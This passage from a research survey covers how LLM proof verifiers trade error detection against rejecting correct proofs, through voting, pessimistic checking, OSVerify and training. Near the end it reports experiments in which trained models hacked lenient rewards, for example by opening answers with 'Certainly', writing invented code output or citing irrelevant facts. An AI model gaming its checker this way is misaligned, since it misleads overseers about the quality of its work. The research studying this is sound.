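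Outside mathematics, Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Within a model family, larger models were generally better at discriminating between cases where the tool would help and cases where it wouldn't, as one would expect of an ability. The threshold for saying yes was specific to each model, and two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, leaned in opposite directions. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations moved its threshold without significantly changing its discrimination, while training on correct answers improved discrimination and also moved the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly found that general instructions mainly changed how readily models refused requests, and had less effect on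 how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones.

A setting that seems to move only a model's threshold can also change its discrimination. Cacioli tested temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and expected it to change c but not discrimination. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all, and he measured how well the probability of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Both c and discrimination changed, and the area under the curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures.

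A higher area under the curve didn't mean that the models knew more. The base version of Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6% while its area under the curve rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Raising the temperature changes which answers the model gives, so trials at different temperatures are not the same test. The same problem affects a verifier that reasons before its verdict, because temperature also changes the reasoning. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't adjust a verifier's strictness alone, and vote shares collected at different temperatures may not lie on a single trade-off curve.

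## Can error detection be raised without rejecting more correct proofs?

A higher TNR clearly shows better discrimination only if the TPR doesn't fall. To raise the TNR, researchers have tried longer reasoning, repeated checks, training, and separating the search for errors from the judgment of them. Some methods mostly make the verifier stricter, but others catch many more errors while rejecting correct proofs at about the same rate.

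### Longer reasoning and majority votes

Pandit and colleagues ran three verifiers on Hard2Verify at low, medium and high reasoning effort. From low to high effort, balanced F1 for single steps rose from 61.5% to 74.6% for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7% to 70.9% for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 started higher and gained less, rising from about 76% to 86%.

These gains are large, but balanced F1 alone doesn't show whether the model got better at detecting errors or only became stricter. At high effort, gpt-oss-120B had a TPR of 94.5% and a TNR of 61.7%. If its TPR was the same at low effort, its TNR there was about 46%, and longer reasoning raised it by 16 points without rejecting more correct steps. But if it accepted 98% of correct steps at low effort, as the most lenient models in the test did, a TNR of about 45% would give the same score, and greater strictness alone could explain the whole change.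 Telling these cases apart requires the TPR and TNR at low effort, but the paper gives them only for high effort.

Pandit and colleagues also tried spending the extra computation on more answers instead of longer ones. For each solution, they collected 32 low-effort answers from gpt-oss-20B, drew between 4 and 16 at random, and took the majority verdict on each step. Balanced F1 hardly changed and stayed well below that of one high-effort answer. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so spending time thinking about each step helps more than combining "rushed" judgments.

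Majority voting can also fail to raise error detection because it returns the verifier's most frequent verdict, which is wrong for errors the verifier usually misses. Suppose the verifier catches each error in one half of a set in 70% of its runs, and each error in the other half in 30%. A single run catches 50% of the errors on average. A majority vote over 15 runs catches 95% of the first half and 5% of the second, which is still 50% overall. Voting makes the verdicts more repeatable, but here the loss on hard errors cancels the gain on easy ones.

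Huang and colleagues also found majority voting almost useless on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Stronger verifiers have the same problem. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 48 proofs that gpt-oss wrote for two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor providing a reference solution fixed this. The vote among varied prompts that Naik and colleagues tested did better.

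### Rejecting a proof after one objection

If a verifier notices an error in only a minority of its runs, a majority vote throws those detections away. Pessimistic verification keeps them by accepting a proof only if every run accepts it. If the runs are independent, the rates after n runs are

TPR after n runs = TPRⁿ

TNR after n runs = 1 − (1 − TNR)ⁿ

For a verifier with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 50%, this gives:

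| Runs | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 93.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| 16 | 44.0% | 100.0% | 72.0% |

The first few runs help a lot, because each one catches half of the remaining flawed proofs and rejects only 5% of the remaining correct ones. After that, few flawed proofs are left to catch, but false rejections keep accumulating. By the sixteenth run, balanced accuracy is back to where it was after the first.

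Real runs are far from independent, because the same model reads the same proof and tends to make the same mistakes. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge 100 correct Putnam solutions 16 times each, and their results imply that it rejected at least two of the solutions all 16 times. If every run had an independent 20% chance of rejecting a correct proof, 16 rejections in a row would almost never happen.

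Dependence between runs weakens both effects in the table. Suppose the verifier rejects half of the flawed proofs in 95% of its runs and the other half in 5%. Suppose also that it rejects a tenth of the correct proofs in half of its runs and never rejects the rest. Its single-run rates are still 95% and 50%, but after eight runs its TPR is 90% and its TNR is 67%, whereas independent runs would give 66% and nearly 100%. How well pessimistic verification works therefore depends on which proofs the verifier rejects in only some of its runs, and the single-run rates don't show that.

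A rule that improves a verifier on one kind of proof can make it too strict on another, as Nie and colleagues' results show. On Hard2Verify, rejecting a proof if GPT-5-mini objected to it in any of 16 runs raised the model's TNR from 66% to 83% without rejecting any of the 37 correct proofs. On the Putnam proofs and a set of research-level proofs, the same rule made the model reject more than 10% of the correct proofs.

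Huang and colleagues, who proposed pessimistic verification as a standalone method, get better results by varying what each run examines. Their progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as any check finds a flaw. This catches obvious errors with little compute and limits close reading to proofs that pass the earlier checks. With at most seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's TNR on the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench rose from about 66% to 82%, while its TPR fell from 92% to 85%. Most of the TNR gain comes from greater strictness. Under the bell-curve assumption, GPT-5-mini would reach a TNR of about 78% just by becoming strict enough to accept 85% of correct proofs, so better discrimination accounts for about four points.

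Judging a proof one step at a time can divide it too finely. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model split each proof into steps, judge each step separately, and accept the proof only if every step passed. Precision rose, but the TPR and overall accuracy fell sharply.

### Some of the lost correct proofs were flawed

TPR may fall less than it appears to, because graders miss errors, as GPT-5's apparent false rejections already showed. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5-mini under the progressive method, Huang and colleagues judged that ten pointed to critical errors, six to minor ones and four to no error. For Gemini 3 Pro, eight out of ten pointed to critical errors. They were assessing their own method, which might have made them generous, but they nearly always dismissed the objections of the weak Qwen3-30B-A3B, which suggests that they weren't accepting everything.

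Hard2Verify also has flawed proofs labeled as correct, despite three rounds of review. Nie and colleagues re-examined its labels and reclassified five of the 42 correct proofs as flawed, which a human expert confirmed. One of the five is about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, and includes the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. A rectangle with one piece across the top and two side by side below is a counterexample, because the cut between the lower two stops at the top piece.

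Five of the 42 proofs labelled correct were mislabelled, which is enough to change a verifier's TPR substantially. GPT-5 rejected six of the 42 in the original test, for a TPR of 86%. If those six included all five mislabelled proofs, its true TPR was 97%. Nobody has published which proofs it rejected, so 97% is an upper limit, but even a careful benchmark can make a strong verifier appear to reject more correct proofs than it does.

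### Training with flawed and correct proofs

Kong and colleagues made the automatic verifier for their proof-writing benchmark by training Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They added one ingredient at a time and measured both rates on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| Reward for right verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
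| Reward for right reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Extra expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 68.3% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Eight-run pessimistic checking | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

Rewarding the model for correct verdicts mostly made it stricter. The next version's reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the expert's, so it got a smaller reward for correctly rejecting a proof for a baseless reason. The TNR rose by another five points and the TPR didn't fall. But with so few proofs, the five-point rise could easily be chance.

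Kong and colleagues then added more expert-marked proofs, again ones that the untrained model was unsure about. Most of them were flawed. The TNR rose to almost 80%, but the verifier now rejected 43% of correct proofs, and its balanced accuracy fell slightly. A model trained mostly on flawed proofs can get a good reward by judging proofs to be flawed by default.

To correct the imbalance, they returned flawed proofs to the models that had written them, along with the expert's suggested corrections. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the repaired versions, and the roughly 1,200 that passed were added to the training set as correct proofs. The verifier's TPR rose by almost 25 points and its TNR fell by less than three. This was by far the largest improvement in the table. A change in strictness alone can't explain it, because the resulting verifier beats the untrained model on both rates.

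Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to a better balance between correct and flawed examples. Making the correct examples by repairing flawed proofs may also have helped. A repaired proof shares its topic, approach and much of its wording with the flawed original, so a verifier can't tell the two apart by style and has to rely on the error. An experiment with the same number of unrelated correct proofs would distinguish between the two explanations.

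The last step was to run the trained verifier eight times and accept a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. This lowered the TPR by only two points, from 81%, and raised the TNR by eight. If the runs had been independent, the TPR would have fallen to 19%. Evidently, the trained verifier nearly always repeats its verdict on correct proofs but changes it more often on flawed ones, which is when pessimistic checking works best.

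The finished verifier also beats GPT-5.5 on both rates, except that its TNR is slightly lower before the eight-run check. This doesn't show that it is better at mathematics, because its training on the same experts' marking taught it which omissions they accept, and GPT-5.5's false rejections come almost entirely from misjudging that. The training set also included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it may have contained the typical mistakes on some of these problems. The verifier might do less well on new problems marked by other people.

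In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result by rewarding only the verdict, not the reasons for it. They trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 20,904 labelled proofs, about two thirds of them correct. The published accuracies for the smallest model imply that its TNR on held-out problems rose from about 44% to 57%, while its TPR stayed near 90%. So rewarding only verdicts doesn't necessarily make a verifier reject more correct proofs. The large share of correct proofs in the training data may have prevented this, but the models and proofs also differed from those of Kong and colleagues.

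Part of this gain seems to depend on how the proofs are written. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the original test proofs, but by only 1.5 to 3.3 points on versions rewritten in the style of a maths forum, a textbook or a research article. That fits Mahdavi and colleagues' suspicion that trained verifiers partly learn what good proofs look like. The training labels also limit what the model could learn. Three language models gave a total of five verdicts on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five agreed, with human checks on a sample. This filter removed proofs with subtle errors that only some of the models detected, and it kept proofs with errors that all of them missed, labelled as correct.

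Training can also accidentally push a verifier towards leniency. Early in training, acceptances were much shorter than rejections, because a rejection has to locate and explain a flaw. One standard method gives each response the same total weight, so each word counts for more in a short response. The method therefore reinforces each word of a superficial but correct acceptance more strongly than each word of a careful rejection. In tests, this method shrank the verifier's reasoning to almost nothing. Giving every word the same weight instead produced ever longer, repetitive answers. Yang and colleagues settled on a mixture of the two.

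### Finding errors and judging them separately

Pessimistic verification trusts every objection, including the baseless ones. Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, published in October 2026, checks each objection before acting on it. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the proof into two parts at a natural boundary, then splits each part again unless it is already a single unit of reasoning.
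2. An error proposer goes through the whole proof and each part in turn, always with the full text in view, and lists possible errors. For each one it has to quote the passage, explain why it fails and say what depends on it.
3. A validator receives one proposed error at a time, together with the problem and the full proof. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial enough to invalidate the proof.
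4. The validator repeats this 16 times for each proposed error. The error's score is the share of runs that call it substantial, and the proof's score is the highest score among its errors.
5. OSVerify rejects the proof if its score reaches a cut-off.

For example, if a proof has three proposed errors that receive 2, 5 and 15 of the 16 votes, its score is 15/16. A cut-off of 15/16 would reject it and a cut-off of 16/16 would let it pass. The proposer should miss as few errors as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, which the validator should then filter out. The "minor" category also lets the validator record a small omission without rejecting the proof.

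Nie and colleagues choose the cut-off by setting a cap on false rejections, for instance 5% of correct proofs, and then taking the highest TNR that respects it:

Maximize TNR, subject to 1 − TPR ≤ cap

Like a comparison at equal TPR, a shared cap largely removes differences in strictness. These are the TNRs at a 5% cap, where "voting" means 16 verdicts on the whole proof with the best cut-off for that method:

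| Model and proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, research-level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, Putnam | 58.1% | 82.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini, research-level | 42.6% | 60.0% | not tested |

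Error detection rises by 15 points or more in most cases when the same model proposes errors and validates them separately. This is the clearest evidence that detection can improve without rejecting more correct proofs, and the method needs no new training.

OSVerify uses a lot of computation, about 187,000 tokens per proof on Hard2Verify, but that doesn't explain its advantage. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, voting reached a TNR of 41% and OSVerify reached 86%. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 changed gpt-oss-120b's TNR from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam proofs and left it at 35.6% on the research-level ones.

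The benefit of voting levels off because more votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the verifier rejects a given proof. If the verifier rejects a particular flawed proof and a particular correct proof in 10% of runs each, even a thousand votes won't distinguish them. Further improvement requires asking the verifier a different question.

Checking a named error is easier than judging a whole proof. A verifier that reads a whole proof may fill a gap without reporting it, but a validator asked whether the proof covers the case where m is even can check that case directly. On the research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's votes separated real, fatal errors from minor or imaginary ones with an area under the trade-off curve of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for separating flawed proofs from correct ones.

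The two figures aren't fully comparable. Human experts labelled the proofs, but GPT-6 Astra classified the proposed errors as real or not. The second figure also tests the validator only on errors that the proposer found. The complete system still misses 42% of the flawed research-level proofs at a 5% cap.

### What limits the gain

OSVerify can reject a flawed proof only if the proposer has raised a suitable objection. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the errors the proposer supplied, so training it brought no improvement. A better search for errors helps in such a case. When Nie and colleagues split the proofs more finely, the TNR rose, mostly in the first two rounds of splitting, and then levelled off.

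The validator also works with other ways of searching for errors. Barkallah and colleagues' method divides a proof into self-contained blocks and checks each one. On Hard2Verify, adding a validator raised its TNR from 89.6% to 94.4% with false rejections capped at 5%, and from 0% to 92.6% with none allowed. The original method had no useful cut-off that accepted every correct proof, because it was limited by baseless objections rather than missed errors.

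Training the validator helped most on the Putnam proofs, where the TNR rose by 19 points. Nie and colleagues trained it on 1,687 proposed errors, of which slightly under half were real and fatal. More than 60% of these examples came from other Putnam problems. Only the correct Putnam solutions in the test are official, so the validator may have learned partly to dismiss objections to solutions in the official style. The four-point gain on the research-level proofs is a better guide to what the training achieved, because those proofs include correct ones written by models and were not used in training.

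The cap is only approximate. Nie and colleagues set each cut-off on the same proofs they used to measure the TNR, so the method was guaranteed to respect the cap on those proofs but not on new ones. The sets are also small, so a single proof can determine the cut-off. A cap of 5% allows two false rejections among the 50 correct Putnam solutions, and one in each of the other two sets, which have 37 and 35 correct proofs. OSVerify's TNR of 70.4% on the Putnam proofs varied by about 14 points when the researchers redrew the validator's votes for the same proofs.

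The Putnam test was repeated with a cut-off chosen on 100 other correct solutions, intended to give 90% confidence that the false rejection rate would stay within a set cap. At a 5% cap, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs (78%) and 2 of 50 correct ones. Voting rejected nothing, because even a unanimous vote against a proof wasn't safe enough evidence. At a 10% cap, voting caught 29% of the flawed proofs and OSVerify caught 81%. OSVerify therefore still outperforms voting in a fairer test, at least when the new proofs resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

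Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found a nontrivial mistake in each, which human experts confirmed, though the main results held after correction. In a separate paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, it found a mistake that had been missed by human readers and in 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. These cases show that a structured search can find errors that strong models miss in ordinary review. They provide little evidence about false rejections, because Nie and colleagues don't report how many unfounded objections the experts had to read.

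## What the two rates mean when a verifier is put to use

A verifier can be useful for one job and nearly worthless for another, even if its error rates stay the same. The share of its verdicts that are right depends on both those rates and the share of proofs that are correct. A wrong verdict matters more or less depending on what happens to the proof next.

### The chance that an accepted proof is correct

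Let p again be the prevalence, the share of proofs that are correct. Out of all the proofs, the verifier accepts a share p × TPR that are correct and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are flawed, so

Chance that an accepted proof is correct = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)]

If a verifier with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 60% checks 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, it accepts 95 of the correct proofs and 360 of the 900 flawed ones. Its precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, is therefore 95 out of 455, or about 21%.

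An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by TPR ÷ (1 − TNR). On whole proofs in Hard2Verify, this factor is about 13.5 for GPT-5 and 1.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. If 10% of proofs are correct, an acceptance from GPT-5 raises the chance that a proof is correct to about 60%, and one from Llama raises it to between 11% and 12%. The TNR matters so much to anyone relying on acceptances because raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the factor, while the same increase in the TPR raises the factor by only about 6%.

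When correct proofs are very rare, even a good verifier's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. In an extreme case, Mahdavi and colleagues gave 48 olympiad proofs, all flawed, to GPT-5. It accepted seven, so its accuracy, which here equals its TNR, was 85.4% (the paper reports 87.2%), yet every acceptance was wrong. If half the proofs had been correct, a verifier with the same TNR and a TPR of 95% would have been right in about 87% of its acceptances.

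The same problem affects a system that keeps writing proofs until the verifier accepts one. If attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted proof is correct equals the precision, however many attempts it took. On a problem where 1% of attempts succeed, with GPT-5's rates on Hard2Verify, the accepted proof would be correct about one time in eight.

Choosing the best of several proofs is a different task, because the verifier only has to rank them. But a ranking can't show that all of them are flawed. In one set that Mahdavi and colleagues used to test selection, only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among their 16 candidates. For the other 15, even a perfect selector would return a flawed proof.

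### How many proofs a person has to read

Mathematicians often use a verifier to decide which proofs deserve a human reading. Nie and colleagues measure the cost by the number of accepted proofs that an expert must read for each correct one among them. This is the number of acceptances divided by the number of correct acceptances, which simplifies to

Readings per correct proof kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p × TPR)

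The 1 is the correct proof itself, and the rest is the flawed proofs that come with it. The table shows how the result changes with prevalence:

| Correct proofs | No verifier | TPR 95%, TNR 60% | TPR 100%, TNR 60% | TPR 95%, TNR 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

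When 5% of proofs are correct, raising the TNR from 60% to 90% cuts the number of proofs to read from nine to three. Eliminating false rejections instead cuts it only from nine to 8.6. When most proofs are correct, a high TNR adds little because there are few flawed proofs to remove.

False rejections become the bigger problem when most proofs are correct. If 95% of proofs are correct, a verifier with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90% rejects about 48 correct proofs and 45 flawed ones in every 1,000. More than half of its rejections are wrong, even though both rates are high.

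The formula doesn't count the correct proofs that the verifier rejects. At a prevalence of 5%, a user whose verifier has a TPR of 50% and a TNR of 99% reads only 1.4 proofs for each correct one, but the verifier rejects half of the correct proofs. If new attempts are easy to generate, the user can make up for this by generating twice as many, but that doesn't help if the verifier rejects the only valid proof of an open problem. This is why Nie and colleagues cap the false rejection rate and then maximize the TNR. Under a 5% cap, OSVerify, which validates each proposed error separately, left 34% fewer flawed research-level proofs to read than voting did.

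A fuller calculation puts a price on each kind of mistake. If a false acceptance costs A and a false rejection costs R, then

Average cost per proof = (1 − p)(1 − TNR) × A + p(1 − TPR) × R

Raising TNR by one point helps more than raising TPR by one point whenever (1 − p) × A is larger than p × R, where p is the share of proofs that are correct, A is the harm from a false acceptance and R is the harm from a false rejection. If 5% of proofs are correct, the two gains are equal only when a false rejection does 19 times as much harm as a false acceptance.

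The same formula shows which of two verifiers to use. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rates that Kong and colleagues measured imply that the strict GPT-5.5 is the better choice when fewer than two thirds of the proofs are correct, and the lenient Claude Opus 4.8 is better when more are. A journal checking proofs by careful authors might therefore reasonably choose Claude.

### Verifiers as training rewards

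The case for putting the TNR first is weaker when a verifier's verdicts train a proof generator. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

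A correct answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a flawed one earns 1 − TNR. The difference between them is the learning signal:

J = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

The two rates count equally in J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If p is now the share of the model's answers to a problem that are correct, Rad and colleagues derive

Rate of change of p = η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

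where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, the model improves, and if J is below zero, it gets worse. Random errors that leave J positive only slow the learning down. The model also can't learn from a problem it never solves, because there is no correct answer to make more likely.

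GPT-4.1's rates for single proof steps on Hard2Verify, 98.2% and 14.1%, give a J of about 0.12. GPT-5's give 0.73. Rad and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the training needed grows in proportion to 1/J. By that rule, training would take about eight times as many steps with GPT-4.1 as with a perfect verifier, and 1.4 times as many with GPT-5. By this theory, a model can learn something even from a very lenient verifier, though a reward for whole proofs would have a different J.

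To test the theory, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. Unit tests determined which programs were correct, and the researchers flipped some of the results at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems. After 1,410 training steps, the averages over five runs were:

| TPR | TNR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
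| 90% | 80% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive and collapsed when J was slightly negative. Training stopped too early to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. The difference is only 1.4 points, but the equation predicts it through σ. On a problem that the model solves one time in eight, learning starts more than twice as fast with a TPR of 30% and a TNR of 100% as with the two rates swapped. The speeds are equal when half of the model's answers are correct, and above that false rejections slow learning more. So prevalence matters here too, though much less than it does for a human reader. It might also explain why Mitsuhashi and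 colleagues found false rejections more damaging in an experiment with random errors on grade-school problems, most of which models already solve. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding.

Other experiments also found that training tolerates random errors, within limits. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the test results for whole groups of programs. With 20% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B ended within a point of the run without flips, though the confidence interval extends to a loss of almost three points. Flipping individual programs' results did more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although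 the resulting J of 0.4 should only have slowed its training.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The theory assumes that errors occur at random, but a real verifier tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by adding them to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Predictable false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

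Predictable false acceptances had much worse effects. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

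The "python" result contradicts the J theory if the theory is extended to such errors. The checker still accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 100% and J could not fall below zero. According to the equation, accuracy should never have declined. It did because the accepted errors shared a way of answering that was usually wrong, and the reward made it more common. The starting TNR did not reveal the problem either, because few answers contained "python" at first. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true value. This raised the starting TNR but made the final result worse.

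Language models used as judges have weaknesses of this kind even when no one plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, training collapsed in five of ten runs on competition mathematics, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a judge that predicted the test results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of what they should have, so the smaller judge's high TPR didn't prevent this decline. However, these were single runs.

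Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effect on a task where both answers and reasons could be checked exactly. Their models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program could compute which facts mattered. One lenient verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient, so adding irrelevant facts did not lower the score. Models trained on it learned to cite almost everything. Their score from the verifier rose to 0.94, while the true quality of their explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact standard instead raised true quality to 0.87. Training on the lenient verifier harmed the explanations in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied widely.

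False acceptances don't always lead to exploitation. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on a widely used set of tests that accepts some wrong programs, and compared it with one trained on far more thorough tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on held-out problems the two models finished within 0.2 points of each other. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already produced the same wrong programs, so training seems to have left existing mistakes in place rather than taught new ones. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

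None of these experiments used proofs, so they can't show how quickly a proof generator would learn to exploit its verifier. Such exploitation is plausible, because verifiers often accept proofs with missing cases or unjustified leaps, and a generator can easily learn to leave out the hard part. A verifier's TNR can also fall during training without any exploitation, because errors by stronger generators are harder to catch. Shao and colleagues therefore update the verifier as well, using extra computation to label the generator's new, harder proofs and then training the verifier on them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) begins a theory of accepted errors that a model can learn to produce more often, but it assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

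For training, J is a reasonable first check, and a verifier with J near zero is useless. If two verifiers have the same J, the one with fewer predictable false acceptances is safer.

### How published rates mislead

All these calculations assume that the two rates are known. In practice, the rates are estimates from a few hundred imperfectly labeled proofs, some of which give away the answer.

Label errors distort the rate for whichever kind of proof is rarer. Suppose a set has 100 correct proofs and 900 flawed ones, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. Graders' agreement of about 90% in the Open Proof Corpus implies this error rate. The labels then mark 95 correct proofs and 45 flawed ones as correct. A perfect verifier accepts the 95 and rejects the 45, so its measured TPR is 68%, while its measured TNR is over 99%. With 900 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones, the measured TPR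 is over 99% and the measured TNR is 68%. Real graders probably overlook errors more often than they invent them, as they did with five proofs in Hard2Verify, and this lowers the measured TPR further in the first case.

Noisy labels also limit how well a test set can rank strong verifiers. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the majority verdict from eight runs of gpt-oss-120B matched the Open Proof Corpus labels on 87.7% of proofs. That leaves so little room for improvement that a better verifier might not score noticeably higher.

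The same set contains shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that doesn't check the mathematics. It rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and accepts the others only if their text contains a row of three hyphens. The rule was right on 65% of the test proofs, compared with 64% for Qwen3-8B and 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used hyphens to separate sections. A small classifier trained on a numerical summary of each text reached 75%, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4. A verifier could pick up the same cues, particularly if it trained on similar proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend sets in which each problem and each generator contributes both correct and flawed work, so that recognizing the topic or the generator doesn't help.

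Small samples are the most common problem. If a verifier accepts k of n correct proofs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its TPR (the Wilson interval) is

[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k) ÷ n + 0.96)] ÷ (n + 3.84)

In the test where Nie and colleagues set the cut-off on separate proofs, OSVerify accepted 48 of 50 correct Putnam solutions. The formula gives a TPR of (49.92 ± 3.33) ÷ 53.84, or 87% to 99%, so the verifier might reject as few as one correct proof in a hundred or more than one in eight. It also rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs, which gives a TNR of 65% to 86% by the same formula.

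At a prevalence of 5%, the measured rates imply 5.4 readings per correct proof kept. The figure falls to 3.6 if both rates are at the favourable ends of their intervals and rises to 8.6 if both are at the unfavourable ends. Even a verifier that rejects none of 37 correct proofs could have a false rejection rate of about 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 correct proofs with no rejections.

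The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they aren't if several concern the same problem. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 make 1,800 yes-or-no judgments on short science answers, and 4.7% were wrong. Treating the verdicts as independent gave a range of about 3.8% to 5.8% for the true error rate. Resampling whole questions gave 2.6% to 6.9%, about twice as wide. The overall figure also combines two very different error rates. Claude credited 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

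### What a report of verifier quality should state

Published figures often lack the details needed to detect these problems. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic answer checkers, points out that benchmark scores depend on the checker's configuration, which researchers almost never report. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for verifiers used in training, and Zhu asks for both error rates against trusted labels, with intervals that treat each question as a cluster. For proof verifiers, a useful report would state:

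- **Both rates as counts.** Give the number of correct proofs accepted and flawed proofs rejected, each out of how many, with confidence intervals that allow for several proofs of the same problem.
- **The proofs.** Name the generators, describe how the researchers selected the proofs, and give the rates separately for each generator.
- **The labels.** State what counts as correct, including the treatment of small omissions, and how often independent graders agreed.
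- **The set-up.** Give the model version, prompt, reasoning effort, number of runs and voting rule, and say whether the verifier saw a reference solution and how often it returned no usable verdict.
- **The cut-off.** Say whether the researchers chose it on separate proofs, and give the rates at several cut-offs if possible.
- **The reasons.** Report how often a rejection identified a real error, since a verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason.
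- **A trivial baseline.** Show how well a rule based on topic, length or formatting does on the same set.
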